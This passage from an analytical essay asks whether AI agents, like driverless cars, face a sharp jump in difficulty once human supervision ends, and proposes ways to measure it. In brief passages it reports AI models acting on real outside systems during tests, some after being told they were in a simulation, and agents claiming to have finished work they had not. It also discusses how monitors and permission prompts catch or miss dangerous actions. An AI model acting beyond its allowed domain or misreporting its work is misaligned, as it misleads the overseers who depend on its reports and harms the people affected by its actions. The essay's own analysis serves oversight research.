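| Autumn 2025 | Elon Musk | Customers' cars unsupervised by the end of 2025 | In October 2026, Tesla was aiming for the second quarter of 2027 |
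| December 2026 | Elon Musk | "99% confident" that unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet known |

Every forecast that named a single date that has now passed was too early. But this is not a random sample, because people remember bold forecasts that fail, and Musk made three of the seven. The forecasters who gave probabilities did better. The Polymarket traders had put the chance at 86% a month earlier and halved it after seeing the first weeks of the service. Christiano also became less confident as evidence came in, going from 60% in 2016 to under 50% by 2018. He was off by about three years on a question that took ten to resolve.

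The forecasts also differ in scope. Robotaxis in chosen cities arrived a few years late, while ordinary cars that can drive anywhere unsupervised haven't arrived. Tesla's latest targets differ in the same way. Lambert reports that the 2027 target applies only to customers' cars that join the robotaxi fleet, inside its limited zones, but six weeks later Musk spoke of the whole Earth. Musk may have meant that the technology will work everywhere, not that Tesla will release it everywhere. Even so, someone who is right to be 99% confident should be wrong about once in a hundred such forecasts, and Musk has been wrong at least twice on nearly the same question.

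Anyone who took the missed dates to mean that driverless cars were a dead end would also have been wrong. *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (Crooked Timber, December 2021) reviewed its author's own mistaken view of the subject, and a reader commented that the hype had probably peaked in 2017 or 2018 and that full automation was "just really hard". The comment was fair, but Waymo passed its first million driverless miles little more than a year later and had driven 271 million by June 2026.

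### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Forecasts of AI more generally have erred in the other direction. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

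These results are a problem for anyone who cites self-driving cars as evidence that people always expect too much of AI. But they don't contradict the driving record, because the forecasts were about different things. FrontierMath scores and revenue can both rise while a system still makes too many errors to work unsupervised. A FrontierMath score counts the problems a model solves, and wrong answers harm nobody. Revenue rises when customers find a product useful, and a coding agent can be very useful to a programmer who still has to check its work.

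If the gap between assistance and full autonomy is as wide for agents as it was for cars, AI companies could keep beating revenue forecasts for years by selling better assistants while repeatedly postponing unsupervised agents. Tesla did something similar on a smaller scale, selling driver assistance to a growing number of customers while missing its target dates for unsupervised driving. Solving the problem everyone regards as the main obstacle can also reveal many smaller ones that each take time to solve.

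Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic about AI. The companies in the table above were also too optimistic about driverless cars, but by years. But Todd scored forecasts over only 18 months, which would hardly have tested the driverless forecasts of 2016.

Todd's findings give some reason to expect unsupervised agents sooner than a typical forecaster would. If the required reliability is fixed, agents will reach it sooner when progress is faster, so people who underestimated how fast models would improve may have set their dates for unsupervised work too late. But this evidence is indirect, and a direct test would score forecasts of when agents will do particular jobs, such as paying a company's suppliers, with nobody checking.

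### When supervised progress does predict

Supervised progress can predict unsupervised safety if the measure tracks the quantity that will matter once supervision ends, covers the same operating domain, and counts errors before a human corrects them. Each of the measures above fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

Disengagements don't measure crashes, and the disengagement data came from California, while the driverless service that Waymo opened in 2020 was in Phoenix. Tesla's supervised crash rate is a closer measure of unsupervised safety, but it leaves out the many crashes that drivers prevented. It also depends on where the cars are driven. Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Since city driving is harder, the crash rate per mile could rise even if the car improved on every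 kind of road.

Waymo came closer to meeting all three conditions in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, or more than 500 years of driving for an average American. All the miles came from the domain in which the company intended to run without drivers. The paper counts contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, including minor ones, rather than treating every takeover as a failure. Whenever a safety driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise and counted any contact in the simulation too.

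The simulation removes the effect of the driver's corrections, but its accuracy depends on how well it predicts what everyone else on the road would have done. The sample was also too small to measure the worst outcomes, since by Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would have had only one or two crashes with serious injuries in 6.1 million miles. The method could therefore support a forecast about minor collisions much better than one about deaths.

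Driverless miles meet the conditions without any simulation, but a company gets this evidence only after removing its drivers. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in serious crashes has barely changed between its recent updates, so each was a good predictor of the next.

Even an accurate forecast of a system's safety isn't enough to predict when it will operate without supervision, because managers and regulators decide how safe it has to be. Waymo and Tesla removed their drivers with very different amounts of evidence, and no one could have predicted those decisions from trends in either company's data.

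California's new rules may let researchers test directly whether supervised performance predicts driverless performance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard braking among the metrics companies must report. The proposed version of the rules covered test cars with and without a safety driver. It counted an event when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour braked harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 meters per second of speed. If a company tests on the same roads before and after removing its safety drivers, researchers could compare the two rates. But hard braking is only loosely related to injuries, and a safety driver who takes over early will prevent some of it.

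## Which causes of the jump in driving are also present for AI agents

Driving without a supervisor is hard partly because of five features of the task. Nobody can undo a crash. The car has only seconds to respond to a hazard, and its steering takes effect before anyone can check it. Unfamiliar situations keep arising on the road, and legal responsibility passes from the driver to the company when there is no longer a driver. An AI agent's task may have most of these features or almost none.

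### Errors that nobody can undo

If an agent makes a bad edit to a draft program, the programmer can go back to the saved version. But *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps, classes completed financial settlements, such as bank transfers, and deleted account archives as irreversible. Some actions can be only partly undone. An agent can send a cancellation after a mistaken message, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

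How common irreversible actions appear depends on whether one counts the tools agents can use or the actions they take. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by how well someone could recover from their effects, and put 21.5% in the least recoverable class. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judged only 0.8% of these actions to be irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer.

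The two figures are compatible, since an agent may have a payment tool and rarely use it. But the 0.8% probably understates the share of jobs that include an irreversible step. Anthropic sampled individual actions, so jobs with many small edits count heavily. If an agent makes 200 reversible edits and then emails a confidential file to the wrong customer, only about 0.5% of its actions are irreversible. The tool ratings are uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 67 moved to a less recoverable class and 75 stayed the same.

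Errors also get harder to undo with time. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's change but also erased whatever another person had written since. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. A supervisor who spots a bad edit immediately can simply reverse it. Without a supervisor, colleagues may build on the edit for a week, which can make it much harder to reverse.

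Few agents can repair such damage themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it found, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is even rarer. This cause therefore applies to payments, deletions and disclosures, but not to drafts that nobody has used yet.

### Decisions within seconds

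An agent drafting a contract can usually wait a day for an answer, unlike a car at speed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These figures don't show that it stopped at the right moments, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied often failed to stop when they should have.

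Some agents do face deadlines. Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency, where the price can move while a person considers the trade, and agents that responded to fire emergencies. (Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.)

More often, the hurry comes from how people use the agent. An agent can issue a hundred commands before its user has read the first, but its developer can make it wait before the few that matter. An agent that pays invoices overnight is less useful if someone must be awake to approve them, but an invoice that waits until morning is a much smaller problem than a car that stops in a freeway lane. Most agent work doesn't require decisions within seconds, although an agent halfway through a database migration may still have no safe place to stop.

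### Outputs that take effect before anyone checks them

To check an agent's work in time, someone must be able to review it before it takes effect and tell whether it is right. Programmers can usually do both, because they can run tests, compare the new code with the old and reject it before customers see it. Anthropic calls software "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight" and notes that checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A legal brief can also be reviewed before it is used, but the reviewer has to be a lawyer to tell whether it is right.

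Developers can also build in a hold before an agent sends a payment or an email. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for such controls in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, but only six clearly showed where a person or policy could stop the agent. Four showed an independent check of the result, and two showed a way to recover. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents themselves, and developers may have controls that the documents don't describe.

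In a Utah pilot program, the AI company Doctronic is testing a system that renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterward. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The biggest change comes after patient 250, when a patient could start taking the wrong drug before a doctor has looked at the case. Pharmacists can still send any renewal to a doctor.

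In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated prescription refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A month later, doctors were still checking every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. Doctronic had said in January that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026), although that figure and the 91% may not measure the same thing.

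In a second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric drugs, the AI passes the first stage only if doctors agree with it more than 98% of the time, and the second only if they agree more than 99% of the time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Yet the State of Utah reported in slides that the doctors reviewing Doctronic's cases agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If the same is true in psychiatry, a human doctor might fail Legion's test. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish harmless differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes. Even 1,250 patients in a row without a harmful error would rule out only harmful error rates above roughly one in 400.

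This cause is weak for code that is tested and reviewed before use. It is stronger for prescriptions, where reviewers disagree, and for payments or messages that an agent sends without a hold.

### An open-ended variety of situations

Like a robotaxi, an agent that runs someone's browser and email may encounter something its developer never imagined, on any website or in any message. An agent that renews prescriptions has a much narrower job. Doctronic's system can't start a new treatment or renew a controlled drug, and Legion's must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

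An agent working in a narrow domain must still recognize when a case falls outside it. Doctronic's system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of the resulting escalations overly cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but some of the extra approvals could be wrong.

A car can compare its position with a map of its operating domain. An agent often has to infer where it is from indirect evidence. For example, it may have to work out whether a database is a test copy or the one that customers use. In 2026, models from several laboratories acted on real outside systems during tests, some after being told that they were in a simulation. The models in these incidents failed to recognize the edge of their operating domain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*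 (2026) disclosed some of the incidents.

Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible and asks a person before the agent uses it. This default is sensible, but it doesn't help when a change in the situation makes a familiar tool dangerous. Open-ended variety is therefore a serious cause of the jump for general-purpose agents. Developers can reduce the variety by giving an agent one narrow job, as the builders of airport shuttles did by walling off the track.

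### Who becomes responsible

Renewing prescriptions is the agent task that comes closest to the shift of responsibility in driverless cars. A doctor who signs a renewal is responsible for it, but no doctor signs one that an AI issues alone. Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and its agreement with Utah preserves injured patients' legal remedies. But Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the agreement unclear about whether the company would be accountable for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget. She says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't settled such questions, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

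Responsibility shifts little when a company stops reviewing an agent's changes to the company's own software. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says accountability for agents in the United States generally falls on the company and its people. The company answers for a change whether or not an employee approved it.

In consumer payments, removing supervision can even increase the user's responsibility. *AI Agents Can Move Money* reports that users will probably bear the first loss, and that those who remove approval requirements may take on more legal risk. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says in the terms of its agent toolkit that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase".

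Such terms may not protect the provider. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that disclaimers placing all responsibility on users may be unenforceable. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, customers can reverse a mistaken transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), a contract can't take this right away. A provider that removes its confirmation screen may therefore bear losses it could otherwise have left with the customer. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds that a plaintiff could argue that the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions is a design defect.

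Liability is the least settled of the five causes, and it may affect agents differently from cars. A robotaxi company pays for its fleet's mistakes, which gives it a reason to keep safety drivers longer. If agent makers can leave users to bear the losses, they have less reason to wait and may release unsupervised agents that are not yet reliable enough.

### How much autonomy people give agents

The other half of Anthropic's February 2026 study follows Claude Code from the start of a session to the end. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking about each step, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes,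 asks a question or is stopped.)

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble. They may also interrupt more often because they attempt harder work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases).

The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model release, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects mattered as well as capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which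 it calls a "deployment overhang".

The study doesn't show that agents no longer need people, so it doesn't count against a late jump. Anthropic contrasts the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. Even if they were, a 50% success rate wouldn't be a reason to stop checking an agent's work.

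Most of the work was also supervised in some way. In the sample of nearly a million actions, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude made these judgments and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true shares could be lower. They could also be higher, because Anthropic can't see whether its customers review the work later. The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so it is weak evidence about agents in medicine or finance.

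The overhang seems real for the approval of individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89%. Removing a supervisor who catches only 13.6% of errors raises the rate of harm by about 16%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and real users might take more care. But the result helps explain why experienced users can stop approving each step without obvious trouble. Anthropic made the classifier the default on several plans in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

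People pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, similarly found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

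The person's knowledge also affected the outcome. Novices at a task reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. The gap remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. People therefore contribute something that the agent lacks. Part of that may be better instructions at the start, which wouldn't require supervision afterward. The study excludes sessions that run without a user, and its data don't show whether anyone later used the code, so it doesn't measure how well agents do alone.

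For coding, then, giving up step-by-step approval was a small change. Any late jump in difficulty would come when nobody reviews the plan or the finished work.

### Tasks with a late jump and tasks without one

The table applies the five causes to city driving and to five jobs an agent might do. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Task | Errors nobody can undo | Seconds to decide | Effect before a check | Open-ended situations | Responsibility moves to the maker |
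|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting code that tests will check | No | No | No | Somewhat | No |
| Paying suppliers from a fixed list | Often | No | Only without a hold | No | Unsettled |
| Renewing prescriptions | Sometimes | No | After the first 250 patients | Limited | Probably |
| Managing someone's email and browser | Yes, for anything sent | Rarely | Only without a hold | Yes | Unsettled |
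| Trading cryptocurrency | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes | Unsettled |

A single cause can be enough to produce a jump, so counting the "yes" entries would repeat the mistake of treating autonomy levels as equal steps. An agent with plenty of time and a short list of suppliers can still send a company's savings to the wrong account. The company can keep the worst error affordable by capping the agent's daily spending, but a car at freeway speed has no comparable setting.

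Trading is most like driving, and a late jump in difficulty seems likely there. Drafting code is least like driving, as long as tests and a reviewer check the code before it reaches customers. Paying suppliers may or may not have a late jump, depending on the spending cap and the hold.

A single job can also include work on both sides of the dividing line, since the agent that drafts a program may then install it on a live website. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the share devoted to deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21% in seven months, while the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. People are giving agents more of the work in which mistakes can affect customers directly, and a good record on drafts is weak evidence that an agent can do that work alone.

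## Measurements that would show whether agents face the same jump

A task's features can suggest where a late jump is likely. Showing that one exists requires comparing the errors agents make with and without a supervisor.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The errors that agents make when working without help can show whether they face a late jump. Falling requests for help can't, because agents should need less help as they improve whether or not there is a jump. The table gives invented figures for a bookkeeping agent, as shares of its tasks.

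| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Serious errors with a supervisor | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Serious errors alone, if there is no late jump | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Serious errors alone, if there is a late jump | 2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Without a late jump, the error rate of the agent working alone falls at the same rate as its error rate with a supervisor. The agent alone then becomes as safe as today's supervised agent in a little over three years. On the trend in the bottom row, that takes about 22 years, even though the top two rows look equally good in both cases. This slower improvement could happen if developers mostly fix the errors that reach customers, which are the ones supervisors miss. The errors supervisors catch produce fewer complaints.

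A late jump should also bring new kinds of failure once supervision ends, as Waymo says happened with its cars.

The last step can be large even if the trends are parallel. Without a late jump in the table, the agent still has to cut its error rate tenfold before it can replace its supervisor. If each earlier step took only a twofold improvement, the last one would be much harder. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of the last step as well as the trend.

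### Assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test, called an "assisted evaluation", that could measure the size of each step. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user, and the evaluator compares its score with a pass mark, T. An agent that scores at least T is at Level 5. Otherwise it tries again with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent. At first the user only approves or rejects actions, as at Level 4. If the agent still scores below T, the user also gives advice and direction, as at Level 3, and so on down the scale. The user logs all this help, and the evaluator uses the log to assign the level at which the agent first reached T.

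Suppose an agent scores 90% alone, 96% with approvals and 99% with consultation.

| Pass mark T | Level assigned |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 |
| 95% | 4 |
| 98% | 3 |
| 99.5% | 2 or lower, if it passes at all |

The agent and its tasks are the same in every row, so a level from this test means little without the pass mark, T. A developer who was free to set T could therefore decide which level the agent gets. Luck also matters when a score is close to T. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 95%, an agent whose true success rate is 94% would pass more than four times in ten.

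The scores are more informative than the level, so an evaluator could run every round, even after the agent passes, and compare the failure rates. In this example, the agent fails 10% of the time when working alone, 4% with approvals and 1% in the Level 3 round. With a pass mark of 99%, it is at Level 3. To reach Level 4, it must cut its failure rate with approvals from 4% to 1%, which takes two halvings. To reach Level 5, it must cut its failure rate when working alone from 10% to 1%, which takes 3.3 halvings. If all the failure rates fall by the same proportion, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 takes only 1.3 more halvings, which is less than the step before it, so this agent has no late jump.

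If the agent had scored only 30% without help, it would have to halve its failure rate 6.1 times to reach Level 5. The last step would then take 4.1 halvings, about twice as many as the step before it. Counting halvings lets us compare the sizes of steps, which the level numbers don't. A last step much larger than the others would be evidence for a late jump. So would a failure rate that falls more slowly without help than with help as new models come out. Steps of similar size and parallel trends in the two failure rates would be evidence against a late jump.

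However, an agent working without its standby user may score low for a trivial reason, such as lacking a password that the user would have typed in, which its developer could fix in a minute. The same agent could also get different levels with different users, because an expert who corrects its plan contributes knowledge that a novice doesn't have.

A success rate also counts a misspelled heading and a deleted database as one failure each, so the evaluator should report serious failures separately. Testing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds, so the paper suggests saving money by starting at the agent's expected level. However, this can skip the rounds needed to compare the steps.

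### Withdrawing supervision at random

A company can't learn much by comparing its supervised and unsupervised agents in ordinary use, because people usually give the unsupervised ones easier or safer work. Assigning tasks at random would remove this bias.

In one possible experiment, an agent fixes bugs in a company's internal software. For a random half of the jobs, a programmer answers the agent's questions and reviews its work as usual. For the other half, nobody does either. All the changes go into a copy of the software that customers don't use, so the company can undo them. Experts who don't know which jobs had a supervisor then look for serious errors. The company repeats the experiment with each new model to see whether the two error rates fall together.

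If 2% of supervised jobs and 4% of unsupervised jobs contain a serious error, the company needs about 1,140 jobs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 of each. The experiment therefore becomes harder to run as agents become more reliable, which is when the answer starts to matter.

The result would support a late jump if the supervised error rate kept falling while the unsupervised rate stayed too high for the company to accept. It would be evidence against a late jump if both rates fell on the same trend until the unsupervised rate was acceptable.

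Matching error rates could also mean that the supervisors weren't paying attention, like the paid testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The company could check for this by planting known errors and counting how many its programmers catch.

Errors can also spread from one job to another. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October, a day after publishing results from an internal model. A sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. If an unsupervised job leaves a similar error in shared code, a supervised job may inherit it, and the two groups will look more alike than they should. Randomly assigning whole projects instead of single jobs would reduce this problem.

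The experiment's most serious limit is that it uses only reversible tasks, when irreversible mistakes are one of the main causes of the jump in driving. A good result on bug fixes would be weak evidence about payments. To test payments, the company could let the agent work alone but hold each transfer until a person had checked it. This would measure the agent's decisions, but not what happens after a wrong payment goes out.

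METR has shown that similar randomized experiments are practical. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training AI models. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. METR varied the model, not the supervision, so the pilot doesn't show how much a person contributed. A researcher could measure this with the same task by varying how much help people may give.

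### Counting unfamiliar failures

A company could test whether supervision hides problems by listing every kind of failure from an agent's supervised runs and finalizing the list before supervision ends. Two people would then independently compare each failure in the unsupervised runs with the list. The company would report the number of failures per thousand unsupervised runs that were of a kind not on the list.

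Some unfamiliar failures would turn up even with a supervisor, because the agent does more work. The Good–Turing method estimates what share of later failures will be unfamiliar by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If 1,000 supervised runs produce 200 failures, and ten kinds of failure occur only once, about 5% of later failures should be unfamiliar. If the next 1,000 runs are unsupervised and also produce 200 failures, about ten should be unfamiliar. Forty would suggest that supervision had been hiding problems, while a number close to ten would suggest that it hadn't. The agent has to do the same mix of work in both periods, since new kinds of work bring new failures even if supervision doesn't change.

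The count of new kinds of failure depends on how broadly the company defines each kind. An email sent to a former employee by mistake is familiar if the list has a single entry for emails sent to the wrong person, but it might be new if the list separates former employees, customers and strangers. Closing the list in advance prevents the company from redrawing the categories after seeing the results.

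A low count could also mean that nobody noticed the failures. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes report finishing work they haven't finished. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that grades an agent on the records it leaves behind instead of its reports, and checks whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent with a 95% success rate would still pass about 36% of the time, so passing isn't conclusive. ThinkingBox also runs agents in isolated sessions, which keeps out many of the surprises that real customers and websites would cause. A company could apply the same kind of check to its live records.

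Anthropic already collects much of the data such a count would need. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company analyzed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

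Numbers from monitoring software don't give a failure rate, because they depend on which failures the software recognizes. Software built around familiar failures may miss unfamiliar ones, so people would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

### Timing the move to unsupervised use

A simpler measure is the time between an agent's first supervised success at a task and its routine unsupervised use. For Waymo, about seven years passed between Karpathy's faultless ride and the driverless service in Phoenix.

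To measure this for agents, a company would record three dates for each kind of task: when an agent first completes it with a person checking, when the agent first needs only approvals, and when most of its work first takes effect without prior human review. The third date could be the first month in which that share reaches at least 90%. The company could then compare the delay between the second and third dates with the delay between the first and second.

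If the last delay were much longer than the earlier one, that would suggest a late jump, especially if it stayed long while first successes came faster. It would count against a late jump if the last delay were no longer than the earlier one and shrank as models improved.

The company must include tasks that still have a supervisor, or it will underestimate the delay. Suppose agents start working unsupervised on three of ten kinds of task after an average of four months, while people still check the other seven after 18 months. The median delay for all ten is more than 18 months.

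The delay also depends on factors besides the agent's performance. A hospital may keep a reviewer because the law requires one, and a small firm may drop its reviewer to save money. A short delay therefore doesn't prove that the agent was ready, and the company would have to check the agent's error rate after the reviewer left.

Existing data cover parts of this process. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. People are therefore trying agents on longer work, but a request doesn't show whether the agent succeeded or whether anyone checked the result.

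Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) tracks one kind of work from investigation to shipped fix. OpenAI uses Codex agents to investigate changes that make ChatGPT slower. In just over three months, the agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations, found the cause in over 600 and proposed fixes for about 400. About 50 of the fixes OpenAI eventually shipped matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and about 15 were exactly what the agents had written.

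The agents diagnosed hundreds of problems, but engineers shipped few of their fixes unchanged. This sharp drop at the end might be a sign of a late jump. However, a fix that didn't ship wasn't necessarily wrong, since engineers may have preferred another solution or not yet reached it. Testing the rejected fixes would show how many would have caused harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

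According to estimates OpenAI published in November 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents complete without help doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The share that failed or needed help fell by only about 30%, from 77% to 54%.

Results also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so one job could have a late jump in difficulty and the other not. Even 79% may be too low for an agent that watches a training run overnight, if a missed fault wastes hours of computing.

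The November figures probably come from a method similar to the one OpenAI described in a September post. An AI classifier judged from researchers' sessions with agents whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to check, leaving it out makes the agents look better than they are.

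The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed during the year. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. In interviews, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, which a success rate on assigned tasks may not measure.

The figures also don't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. An agent that stops and says it is stuck is much safer than one that delivers a wrong result as finished. The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't favor either hypothesis, because we would expect agents to complete more tasks without help under both. OpenAI could test for a late jump by giving each new model the same tasks, with and without help, and reporting the serious errors in each case.

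Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator graded it on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where humans are not involved. Anthropic weighted the results by the human working time the tasks represent.

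The 26% is all AL4 work, which a person still supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses and repairs a broken data pipeline, tests the fix, then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so the rapid rise happened entirely below the step to unsupervised operation.

The rise may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. A small improvement can move many tasks up a level at once, for example if Claude goes from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55%, and so now does most of it. Claude also graded its own work, although people could check a sample of the grades.

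The scale could still provide useful evidence over time. Work led by Claude went from almost nothing to a quarter of the total in six months. If the share of fully autonomous work (AL5) rose similarly over the following year without more serious errors, that would be good evidence against a late jump in AI research. If AI came to lead most of the work while the AL5 share stayed near zero, that would look more like the history of driving. Even then, Anthropic might be keeping supervisors as a precaution, so an outsider would also need to know how often those supervisors still caught serious errors.

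METR examined, from inside Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

A researcher can work faster with an agent while still correcting its mistakes, so faster research doesn't show that supervision has become unnecessary. The assessment also wasn't a controlled experiment. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

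Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, the evaluators could remove review from a random sample of the reversible work and publish the error rates without revealing the research.
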